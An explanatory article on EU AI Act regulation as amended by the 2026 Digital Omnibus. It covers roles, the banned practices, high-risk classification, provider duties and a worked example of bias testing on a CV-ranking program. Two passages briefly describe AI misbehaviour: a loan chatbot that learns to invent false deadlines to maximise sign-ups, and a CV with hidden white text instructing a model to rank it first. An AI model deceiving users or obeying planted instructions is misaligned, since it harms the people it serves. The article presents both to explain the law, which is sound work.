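# How regulation sets limits for AI systems and makes someone answer for them

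## What a rule on AI binds, and whom

AI regulation sets legal limits on artificial intelligence systems and holds someone responsible when a system exceeds them. It covers software that ranks job applications, chatbots, AI components in medical devices, and the large language models on which many other products run. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, commonly known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (the Omnibus), amended it in July 2026. The AI Act adds to older law on data protection, discrimination, employment and consumer protection, which still applies to AI.

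Law binds people and organisations. A program has no money to pay a fine or compensate a victim, so a legal limit on a machine is in practice a duty on somebody to build it in a certain way, test it, supervise it or take it off the market. A 2024 case against Air Canada is an example. The chatbot on the airline's website had given a passenger, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about a discount, and he took a last-minute flight that he would otherwise have skipped. The airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a Canadian body that hears small claims, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. *Moffatt v Air Canada* (Sookman, 2024) recounts that the tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called it "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. The tribunal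 held the airline responsible for the chatbot because it was part of the airline's website.

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it negligently gave him false or misleading information, and that he suffered a loss because he reasonably relied on that information. These requirements all concern the airline or the passenger, so the tribunal could decide the case without deciding what the chatbot knew or meant.

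### Provider, deployer and affected person

Suppose a software firm in Lyon sells a program that sorts CVs. A hospital in Ghent uses it to shortlist nurses, and a nurse applies for a job there.

The firm is the provider, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, even free of charge. The hospital is the deployer, a person or body "using an AI system under its authority" for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. The nurse is an affected person because the hospital uses the program's output about her, even if she has never heard of the program. None of Article 3's 68 definitions covers affected persons, but Article 2, in the 2024 text that AGORA's *EU AI Act* reproduces, includes "affected persons that are located in the Union" among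 those to whom the Act applies. The nurse is not an "operator", the Act's collective term for the businesses and bodies in the supply chain. The Act protects her and gives her some rights but no duties.

*Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) maps six operator roles that carry duties: provider, deployer, importer, distributor, product manufacturer and authorised representative of a foreign provider. One body can hold several roles. If the hospital's own IT department had written the program, the hospital would be both provider and deployer. The Act can also apply to operators outside the Union. A recruiter in Boston who runs the program and sends the shortlist to Ghent is within its scope, because someone uses the output in the Union.

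Roles can also pass from one company to another. If a firm turns another company's general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants, that firm becomes the provider of the new, high-risk system. Under the amended Article 25, printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. These duties don't apply if it had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

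According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the provider of a high-risk system must identify and evaluate risks, apply controls and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, while the deployer must follow the instructions, monitor performance and keep logs. This division is practical because the firm in Lyon, unlike the hospital, can retrain the model, while normally only the hospital sees which nurses the program turns down.

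### Four kinds of rule

Rules on AI also differ in when they apply. A ban applies first, before anyone sells or uses the system. The AI Act forbids emotion recognition in workplaces, with limited exceptions, so the firm may not sell the hospital a tool for reading its nurses' moods, and the hospital may not use one, however accurate it is.

The law allows some AI systems, such as CV-sorting software, to be sold only if they first meet certain requirements. The software's provider will have to manage risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logs and make human oversight possible. The software must then go through a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the requirements.

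Once the system is running, the hospital must monitor it, and the firm must collect and review its customers' experience with it in case something needs correcting. If the correction fails, an authority can order a withdrawal, which keeps further copies from reaching the market, or a recall, which gets the copies already in use returned or disabled.

Compensation, which Moffatt sought, comes last, after the harm. The AI Act contains no general right to damages. Its ninth recital (recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law) leaves people's existing rights to compensation under other EU law "unaffected and fully applicable". A nurse whom the program wrongly screened out could complain to a national authority under the AI Act, but to get money she would have to use the law on discrimination, data protection or defective products.

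A rule that applies before an AI system is sold can prevent an injury, but whoever writes it can't know how future systems will fail. A court that awards compensation can examine the facts of the case, but it acts only after the damage is done, and only if the victim has noticed it. Noticing is hard for rejected job applicants, because employers seldom explain how they drew up a shortlist.

### The AI Act in outline

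Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the AI Act "a product safety legislation at heart". *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) traces the Act's method to a 1985 resolution on what the EU called the New Approach. Legislators write the essential requirements in general terms, and European standards bodies turn them into technical specifications. The manufacturer checks its own product or, for some products, has an approved outside body check it. It then attaches the CE mark and may sell the product throughout the EU. National market surveillance authorities inspect products already on sale.

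The AI Act adopted this system more or less whole. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius found that much of the draft's wording came from a 2008 decision on product safety. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points to Article 74(1), under which every mention of a "product" in the EU's general regulation on market surveillance includes AI systems.

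When the European Commission published its first AI strategy in 2018, it planned ethics guidelines and no new regulation. Smuha attributes the later decision to regulate to legal gaps that the Commission's own expert group had pointed out, pressure from civil society, and companies that wanted legal certainty. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Parliament and the governments of the member states reached a compromise in December 2023. The Act was meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and to stop the 27 member states from each writing a different AI law. Because of this second aim, a member state may not add its own restrictions on AI systems unless the Act allows it, though the states keep some room, for instance to protect workers better.

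Scholars disagree about whether product law suits AI. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe a hybrid of two legal traditions, product safety and fundamental rights, and warn that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between them. Kaminski (2026) examines what follows from treating AI systems as products rather than as bureaucratic processes. The distinction might matter for the CV program because, unlike a sharp edge on a toy, unfair treatment depends partly on who applies and on how the hospital's recruiters use the ranking. Inspecting the program in Lyon can therefore reveal only some of the ways it might treat people unfairly.

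Within this framework the Act sorts AI systems by risk, which it defines as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The European Commission's *AI Act* distinguishes four levels:

| Level | Examples | What the Act does |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work | Bans the practice |
| High risk | CV sorting, exam scoring, credit scoring; AI in robot-assisted surgery | Allows the system if it meets set requirements |
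| Limited risk | Chatbots; systems that generate images or text | Requires openness about the use of AI |
| Minimal or no risk | Most other systems | Adds no new requirements |

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be part of a product, such as a medical device, that already falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or it may serve one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. The Act does not cover military, defence or national-security systems, or systems that exist solely for scientific research.

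The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The chapter was not in the 2021 draft; legislators added it after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Classifying by use works poorly for a model with open-ended uses, so the Act regulates systems according to their risks and models according to their capabilities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) puts it. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models, rather than a national authority.

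### What applies now, and what comes later

The EU brought the Act into application in stages, and the Omnibus moved some of them at the last moment. High-risk rules for the Annex III uses were due on 2 August 2026. According to the Official Journal text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council, which represents the governments, took its decision on 29 June. Their presidents signed the law on 8 July, and it appeared on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The reason it gives for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) judged the postponement the most consequential of the changes. With the new dates, and the unchanged ones from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*,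 the position is this:

- Since 2 February 2025: the definitions, the duty to promote staff's understanding of AI, and the original eight bans.
- Since 2 August 2025: the duties of providers of general-purpose AI models.
- Since 2 August 2026: most other rules, including transparency duties, and the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models.
- Since 2 December 2026: the Omnibus's two new bans, on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. Providers whose generative systems were on the market before August 2026 must also mark the output as artificial from this date.
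- From 2 December 2027: the high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III.
- From 2 August 2028: the high-risk rules for AI in the regulated products of Annex I.

So in December 2026 the firm in Lyon has no high-risk requirements to meet, and the nurse in Ghent depends mainly on the older law. Even after the 2027 date, some systems will be exempt. If the firm lawfully sells a first copy before 2 December 2027, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. The exemption does not apply to the bans, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Software of this sort rarely goes unchanged for years, so the exemption may be shorter in practice than on paper, but much depends on which updates the authorities treat as significant.

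### The argument for legal limits

The case for regulating AI in this way rests on five premises.

1. *Some AI harms fall on people who did not choose the risk.* The nurse did not pick the program and could not have negotiated over it. The recitals of the Omnibus supply a starker example in the victims of "nudification" apps, who need never have used one. If all the risk fell on willing buyers, honest information and ordinary contract law might be enough.

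2. *Legislators can state limits so that a breach is recognisable.* The IACL-AIDC Blog's *The EU AI Act*, a post on a forum for constitutional lawyers, locates a difficulty here. Product rules have so far relied on quantities that an inspector can measure, while the content of a right such as non-discrimination emerges afterwards, case by case. A chemist can measure the lead in a toy's paint. There is no comparable reading for an unfair shortlist.

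3. *Developers can make systems keep to the limits.* A duty to be accurate or robust does not supply the engineering. Where the engineering is missing, the law can still forbid the sale or the use, but then everyone loses the benefits of the system as well.

4. *Courts and authorities can make an identifiable party answer.* Air Canada was an easy case, with one company and one website. If a model developer, a software firm and a hospital all contributed to the same wrong decision, each can point to the other two, and the affected person may not know that the first two exist.

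5. *Authorities find and punish breaches often enough to change conduct.* A company that expects no inspection has little reason beyond its own conscience and reputation to pay for compliance. On the AI Act's high-risk rules there is no evidence yet either way, since nobody can breach them before December 2027. What evidence there is has to come from the bans, from older laws and from other countries.

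## Forbidden uses, high-risk uses and the intended purpose

Most of the AI Act's limits apply to uses of AI rather than to the technology itself. At an automated border gate, for example, a camera compares a traveller's face with the photograph stored in her passport. The Act treats this as verification, which it does not class as high-risk. If the gate also checks her face against a criminal database, the system counts as remote biometric identification, which is high-risk, although the camera and much of the software may be the same. The Act bans police from running such checks live on passers-by in a public square, with narrow exceptions.

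The border gate is an example from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to explain which systems are high-risk, but it published this draft on 19 May. The consultation ran until 23 July, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expected the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. But they give the Commission's official reading, with worked examples, and national authorities will probably start from it.

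### What a system is for

The class of a system depends on its *intended purpose*, which the Act leaves the provider to declare. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition of the amended text, reproduces the definition in Article 3(12). The intended purpose is the use the provider means the system to have, including the specific context and conditions of use, as shown by what the provider has written or said in the instructions, the technical documentation and the sales material. If the instructions for the CV program from Lyon describe a filing tool, but the provider promises the hospital its ten best candidates in the brochure, that promise also counts as evidence of the intended purpose.

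*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or predictable interaction with other systems. For example, the hospital might use the program to decide which temporary nurses to keep on. Such misuse does not normally change a system's class, but if the system is already high-risk, its provider must assess the risks of misuse as well as those of proper use.

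A *substantial modification* is a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose that the provider assessed. If the firm in Lyon retrains its program every quarter and covered this in its assessment, the retraining is not a substantial modification, but an unplanned update that makes the program score video interviews probably would be.

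These definitions decide when responsibility changes hands. Under Article 25, a deployer, importer, distributor or other third party takes on a provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
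- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general chatbot, so that the system becomes high-risk.

So if the hospital's IT staff rebuilt the CV program to score video interviews, the hospital would become a provider and would have to put the system through a conformity assessment itself. That is a heavy burden for an organisation that has never trained a model, and a good reason not to modify purchased software.

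A change of purpose is harder to identify than a change of name. The Act defines the intended purpose by the provider's documents, which a hospital using the system can't rewrite. A company that packages a general chatbot as a recruitment tool, with new instructions and advertising, has clearly changed its purpose. It is less clear whether a manager who starts asking the chatbot to compare applicants has also changed its purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should address this.

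### The original eight bans

Article 5 forbids certain practices whatever tests or paperwork a provider can show. The eight bans in force since February 2025 have these elements:

| Practice | What makes it illegal | What the ban leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Persuasion without such techniques or without significant harm |
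| Exploiting vulnerability | The system exploits someone's age, disability or social or economic situation, distorts their behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm | Influence that does not distort behaviour materially |
| Social scoring | A score for social behaviour or personal characteristics over time leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment | Scores that lead to neither result |
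| Predicting crime from a profile | The system assesses the risk that a person will commit an offence solely from profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts about a crime |
| Scraping faces | Untargeted collection from the internet or CCTV creates or expands a facial recognition database | Targeted collection |
| Reading emotions | The system infers people's emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety reasons |
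| Sorting people by their bodies | Biometric data serve to infer an individual's race, politics, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets; some police work |
| Live remote identification | Police identify people in publicly accessible spaces in real time | Three kinds of search, under strict conditions |

Because the ban on predicting crime contains the word "solely", a police tool that combines a personality profile with verifiable evidence about a particular crime may escape the ban and be classed as high-risk instead. The European Commission expects most systems that benefit from an exception in Article 5 to be classed as high-risk too.

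The ban on live identification covers only use, so it does not stop companies from selling the equipment. Police may use live identification to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A national law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must authorise it in advance. In an emergency, the police can start first and apply within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the data and results.

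### What an authority must prove: manipulation

The ban on manipulation shows how much can lie between a disturbing product and an illegal one. Imagine a lending app whose chatbot tells users that an offer expires in ten minutes. The deadline is false, and a user who would otherwise have compared prices signs for a loan at a ruinous rate. An authority that wants to apply Article 5(1)(a) has to establish five things:

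1. A company placed the system on the market or put it into service, or somebody used it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques, which work beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The objective or the effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
4. This leads people to a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
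5. Significant harm to them or to others results, or is reasonably likely to.

The word "purposefully" can complicate even an apparently easy case of deception, such as a false deadline. If a manager wrote the ten minutes into the chatbot's instructions, the purpose is on record. But if the company only trained the chatbot to maximise signed loans, and the false deadline emerged from that training, nobody chose to use it. The authority could reply that the company noticed what was happening and kept the chatbot running. It would not have to prove that the company wanted to distort anyone's behaviour, since the effect is enough.

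The company's own experiments could provide evidence of whether the deadline changed users' decisions. Suppose 9 per cent of users who saw the deadline signed, compared with 4 per cent of similar users who didn't. These figures cannot identify which borrowers would have declined the loan without the deadline, but the ban covers effects on groups as well as individuals. The harm must also be significant, a term the Act does not define. It probably covers a ruinous loan but not an unwanted ten-euro subscription.

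The neighbouring ban on exploiting vulnerability might be easier to enforce here. The authority would have to show that the app took advantage of users' economic situation, such as heavy debt, but not that it used a hidden or deceptive technique. It would still need similar proof of distorted behaviour and significant harm. Even a truthful message could be illegal if the lender aimed it at people it knew to be desperate.

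### The two bans added in December 2026

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also covered AI systems that generate or alter two kinds of sexual material. The first is realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The second is child sexual abuse material, which is covered regardless of consent. This second ban exempts activities that national law permits, and the European Union gives as examples police investigations and tests of whether a system complies with the ban.

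A provider can break these bans in two ways. It can supply a system whose intended purpose is to make such material, like a "nudification" app. It can also supply a system for other purposes, like a general image generator, without reasonable and adequate safeguards, if users can foreseeably and reproducibly get such material from it without significant technical modification. Foreseeable misuse, which by definition lies outside the intended purpose, can therefore make the sale illegal.

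The European Union lists cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse as examples of safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A determined user getting around them once therefore does not prove a breach. But the provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report, so ignoring complaints could make an otherwise defensible product illegal.

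A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material. An advertising agency that uses a badly protected image generator for lawful pictures does not break it, even if the generator produces a forbidden image by accident. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes personal, non-professional activity, so a pupil who makes such an image of a classmate at home seems to fall outside the Act. The classmate then has to rely on criminal law and on national remedies for privacy and dignity.

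The ban on intimate images depends on whether the person's face, voice or body is realistic. An absurd background therefore doesn't exempt an image, but a cartoonish or physically impossible body does. Someone may brighten an existing nude photograph or change its background, but may not make it reveal more of the body without consent. Medical uses such as mammograms remain allowed, even for an unconscious patient in an emergency.

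### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6(1) covers AI in products under the Annex I safety laws, such as toys, lifts, gas appliances and medical devices. Such AI is high-risk if it is a *safety component* of the product or the regulated product itself, and those laws require a third-party conformity assessment for that kind of product. Some of these laws let the manufacturer avoid that assessment by following harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that give a presumption of compliance. The European Union kept this option in the Omnibus, but using it doesn't stop the AI from being high-risk.

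AI is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Commission gives two examples from household heating. An AI system that tunes a gas appliance to burn efficiently is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or a fire, even though safety is not its purpose. A system that learns when the family is at home and adjusts the heating schedule is not a safety component, because its failure could leave the house cold or raise the bill but would not endanger anyone.

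The Omnibus has since added a similar distinction to Article 6. AI that is used only for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A product also does not meet the second condition if it needs outside assessment solely for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

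Article 6(2) classifies the uses listed in Annex III as high-risk, whatever product they belong to. The annex has eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration and border control; and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses listed within each area count. In education, for example, the list includes AI systems that decide admissions, but a system isn't high-risk just because a school uses it. The Commission may add uses within the eight areas if they carry at least as much risk as those already listed, but adding a new area would require new legislation.

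Adding a human to the process does not take a system off the high-risk list. The European Commission reasons that a person who reviews the output cannot change the system's purpose. The Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, so it would be odd if providing that oversight exempted a system from the requirement.

### Exemptions, and how profiling cancels them

A system with an Annex III use can still escape the class under Article 6(3) if it does not materially influence decisions or otherwise pose a significant risk of harm. The provider must show that at least one of four conditions applies:

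- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade the pupil wants to enter.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper review. A check on whether a teacher marks inconsistently is an example.
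- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing files or finding the relevant legal provisions.

The European Commission interprets these conditions narrowly. A tool that sorts visa documents into fixed folders can qualify as performing a narrow procedural task, but not if it labels some documents "useful" and others "less useful", because those labels rate each document's value for the decision.

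*Profiling* cancels all four exemptions. EU data protection law defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. In one of the Commission's examples, a company uses AI to look for inconsistencies in its hiring decisions. The tool can be exempt if it works only on anonymised records of completed decisions. If it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it profiles them and is high-risk, even though they are not the job applicants.

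A provider also cannot obtain an exemption by splitting a system into parts that look harmless on their own. If several modules together materially influence a decision about someone, the Commission treats them as one system, and it does the same with AI agents that coordinate their actions.

### Four cases

The CV-ranking program from Lyon is high-risk. Annex III lists systems for analysing and filtering job applications and for evaluating candidates, and the European Commission gives almost exactly this program as an example. The firm's recruiters may override the ranking, but it is still a primary input to their decision. The firm doesn't qualify for an exemption, because the program uses personal data to evaluate each applicant's suitability, which is profiling.

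Suppose the firm sells a simpler program that extracts each applicant's education and work history and puts them in a database. The Commission considers such a tool exempt, even if recruiters can search the database. Its draft calls the work a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks, a slight inconsistency that doesn't change the result.

The difference is smaller than it looks, however. The Commission also describes a sourcing tool that lets recruiters type in criteria such as years of experience and returns a shortlist of matching people. That tool is high-risk. A search of the firm's database for nurses with five years in intensive care also returns a list of matching people. The firm would have a stronger case that its program is not high-risk if the program only displayed what the recruiters asked for, and a much weaker case if it sorted the results by "best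 match".

A general chatbot can be high-risk if a clinic uses it for triage. Annex III includes systems for emergency patient triage, and the Commission's examples include a chatbot that sorts people in a mental health crisis by urgency. A triage system that counts as a medical device can instead be high-risk under Annex I. If the clinic uses its chatbot only to book appointments, neither route applies.

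Suppose the clinic does use the chatbot to sort emergencies, although the chatbot's provider never intended this. If the clinic writes triage instructions for the chatbot and offers it to patients on its website, it has given the system a new purpose and probably becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. If a receptionist only pastes symptoms into the chatbot on busy mornings, the answer is uncertain. On a strict reading, the original provider's documents still define the purpose and her use is misuse, so patients depend on a triage system for which nobody has a high-risk provider's duties. On a broader reading, the clinic has changed the purpose in practice, and a small medical practice becomes the provider of a model it cannot inspect. Neither result is attractive, but on the broader reading someone must at least answer for the system.

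When a general chatbot's terms forbid high-risk uses, the European Commission looks at everything the provider publishes. If the provider presents the chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the forbidden use. For example, a chatbot is high-risk if its terms prohibit use in recruitment but the provider's website shows a manager using it to shortlist applicants.

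If the company clearly excludes recruitment in all its materials but employers use the chatbot to rank CVs anyway, its system stays out of the high-risk class. The employers are misusing it or, if they have changed its purpose, have become providers themselves. The draft guidelines do not say that the company's position changes when it learns that thousands of employers do this. Under the new bans on sexual material, by contrast, the provider has to correct misuse once it has observed it.

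### Can providers write their way out?

Critics can object that this scheme lets the provider choose the category of its own system. The provider declares the purpose and decides whether an exemption applies, and it saves the cost of compliance if it decides that one does. It might rename a CV-ranking program a "candidate organiser" without changing what the program does.

Several rules make it harder for a provider to avoid regulation through the purpose it declares. The declared purpose must match the advertising, so a firm that wants to sell a ranking program has to tell customers that it ranks. Profiling still counts as profiling if the provider labels it something else. For AI in regulated products, the danger caused by a failure counts regardless of what the provider intended. A provider that claims an exemption must also document its reasoning before the sale and register the system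 in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the database entry but kept the duty to register. Authorities can reclassify a system, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

These answers are strongest for specialised products, whose makers have to advertise what the products do. A general chatbot doesn't need such advertising, because employers can discover for themselves that it will rank CVs. Registration also misses some systems, because it applies only to providers who accept that their system has an Annex III use and claim an exemption. If a provider maintains that its system has no such use, it registers nothing, and an authority has to find the system some other way.

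Honest providers may be unable to tell which class their product is in. The searchable CV database and the sourcing tool differ so little that a careful firm could put its product in the wrong class. Many misclassifications will therefore probably be mistakes rather than attempts to evade the rules.

### South Korea's "high-impact" class

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also classifies AI largely by use. A system is "high-impact" if it may significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights and operates in one of the fields the law lists. These include energy, drinking water, healthcare, transport, hiring, lending, public services and the assessment of school pupils. The CV-ranking program would probably count as high-impact too.

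The EU and Korean laws treat doubtful cases differently. In the EU, a use listed in Annex III makes a system high-risk unless the provider can establish an exemption. The Korean definition requires a serious impact, so a system in a listed field may fall outside the class because its effects are minor. A Korean operator must check in advance whether its system is high-impact, and it may ask the Minister of Science and ICT to confirm the answer. European providers can consult the Commission's service desk or a market surveillance authority, but they classify the system themselves and bear the risk of getting it wrong.

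The Korean Act has no counterpart to Article 5. It does not ban an employer in Seoul from using software to read nurses' moods, so any prohibition would have to come from other Korean law, such as the rules on personal data.

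## Safety requirements for high-risk systems

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems use terms such as "appropriate", "sufficiently representative" and "acceptable". Engineers can't test for these directly, so someone has to decide what to measure for each term and which results count as a failure. The Act leaves most of these decisions to the provider, who can rely on technical standards once they exist.

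### What the provider must do

The first requirement, in Article 9, is risk management. The provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. It must also revise this analysis after the sale, when customers' data may reveal unexpected risks. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The firm in Lyon must therefore address a ranking that disadvantages older nurses, but not a prejudiced interview panel in Ghent.

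The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, rather than only warn about them in the manual. It must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, inform the deployer and, where appropriate, train the deployer. Before selling the system, the provider must also test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance.

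Article 10 requires the data used for training, validation and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also fit the place and setting of use, so job applications to French hospitals may be unsuitable for training a program that ranks nurses in Belgium. The provider has to examine the data for bias and state what it assumes the data measure. Stating this assumption can expose a serious mistake. For example, a provider might assume that hospitals' past hiring records measure only nurses' ability, when they also reflect recruiters' preferences, and a program trained on those records will learn both.

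Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions for interpreting the system's output and using it properly. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, the circumstances that may reduce that accuracy, and known risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also describe the human oversight measures that Article 14 requires.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. A robust system handles errors and inconsistencies in its surroundings, such as a two-column CV that the program reads in the wrong order. Systems that keep learning after they are sold need protection against feedback loops. If the program learns from the hospital's hiring decisions, and the hospital hires only from the program's shortlist, the program gets no data that could correct its mistakes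 about the people it rejected. Cybersecurity includes protection against attacks specific to AI. For example, someone may tamper with the training data, or an applicant may hide white text in a CV that instructs the model to rank it first.

Article 17 covers quality management within the company that provides the system. The provider must have written procedures for design, testing, data, later modifications, monitoring after the sale and reporting serious incidents. It must also set out which managers and staff are responsible for what. A small firm may meet these requirements in a simpler way but may not offer less protection, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's edition.

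### A CV program with a good average

Suppose the firm in Lyon tests its program on 10,000 old applications for nursing jobs. Experienced nurses have judged from each application whether the applicant was qualified, without seeing the program's ranking. The applicants belong to two ethnic groups, A and B.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
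| Qualified applicants whom the program rejects | 96 | 60 | 156 |
| Wrongly rejected share of the qualified | 6% | 15% | 7.8% |

The program also shortlists 400 of the 8,000 unqualified applicants. Together with the 156 wrong rejections, that makes 556 errors, so the program is right about 94.4 per cent of applicants, and the firm could truthfully advertise this figure. Yet the program rejects qualified nurses in group B two and a half times as often as those in group A. This difference has little effect on overall accuracy because qualified members of group B make up only 4 per cent of the applicants tested. If the program rejected 30 per cent of them instead of 15, its overall accuracy would fall by 0.6 points, to 93.8 per cent.

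So the firm has to measure errors separately for each group and test enough people in each. With 400 qualified applicants in group B, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 15 per cent rejection rate runs from about 12 to 19 per cent. For group A it runs from about 5 to 7 per cent, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the test had included only 20 qualified applicants from group B and the program had rejected three, the rate would still be 15 per cent, but the interval would run from about 5 to 36 per cent. The firm could then truthfully report that it had found no clear difference, because it had tested too few people to detect one.

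To fill in the table, the firm must also know each applicant's ethnic origin, which EU data protection law normally forbids companies to process. Article 4a of the Omnibus, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, makes an exception for finding and correcting bias. The firm may use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must restrict access to the data, pass them to nobody else, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. Even with this exception, the firm may have to ask applicants to volunteer their ethnic origin, because CVs rarely state it.

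The firm has to decide what to do about the gap. It could look for the cause (perhaps the program marks down diplomas from unfamiliar nursing schools) and retrain the program with better examples. It could lower the pass mark for group B only, but discrimination law may forbid treating applicants differently because of their ethnic origin. Or it could lower the pass mark for everyone. Suppose this reduces wrong rejections to 3 per cent in group A and 8 per cent in group B, but raises the number of unqualified applicants on the shortlist from 400 to 900.

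Whether that is an improvement depends on the metric. The gap between the groups shrinks from 9 percentage points to 5, but the ratio grows from 2.5 to about 2.7 and overall accuracy drops from 94.4 to 90.2 per cent. Fewer qualified nurses in both groups miss out on an interview, but the hospital's recruiters have more unsuitable CVs to read. The firm cannot use a statistical method to decide which of these results to prefer.

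Whatever it chooses, the firm has to record in its technical documentation the test, the measures it took and the remaining risk. It must also tell the hospital. Article 13 requires the provider to disclose any known circumstance that may put fundamental rights at risk, so a firm that has seen the table and gives the hospital only the 94.4 per cent would probably breach the article. A reluctant provider might object that the article requires figures on specific groups only "when appropriate", but the duty to disclose known circumstances does not have that qualification. The nurse is not entitled to the instructions, which the provider writes for deployers.

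### Acceptable to whom?

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the provider has taken its measures. Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The Act sets no numerical threshold for this, and the provision doesn't specify who makes the judgment. In practice the provider makes it first, and an outside assessor, an authority or a court may later disagree.

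There is a good reason for leaving out the number, since one limit for all high-risk systems would be too strict for some and dangerously lax for others. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) points out that a rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. The paper proposes that general standards set the testing methods and that separate profiles for each sector set the pass marks. A profile for hospital triage, for example, could specify what share of real emergencies a system must catch.

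Without such a profile, the firm in Lyon sets its own limit, within constraints. It must define its thresholds before the test, so it can't see the 15 per cent result and then declare anything under 20 acceptable. It must also do what is technically feasible. If a competitor's program wrongly rejects 7 per cent of qualified applicants in both groups, the firm will struggle to argue that 15 per cent was the best it could do. Even if the firm carefully documented its approval of the risk, a court could still find that the program unlawfully discriminated against group B.

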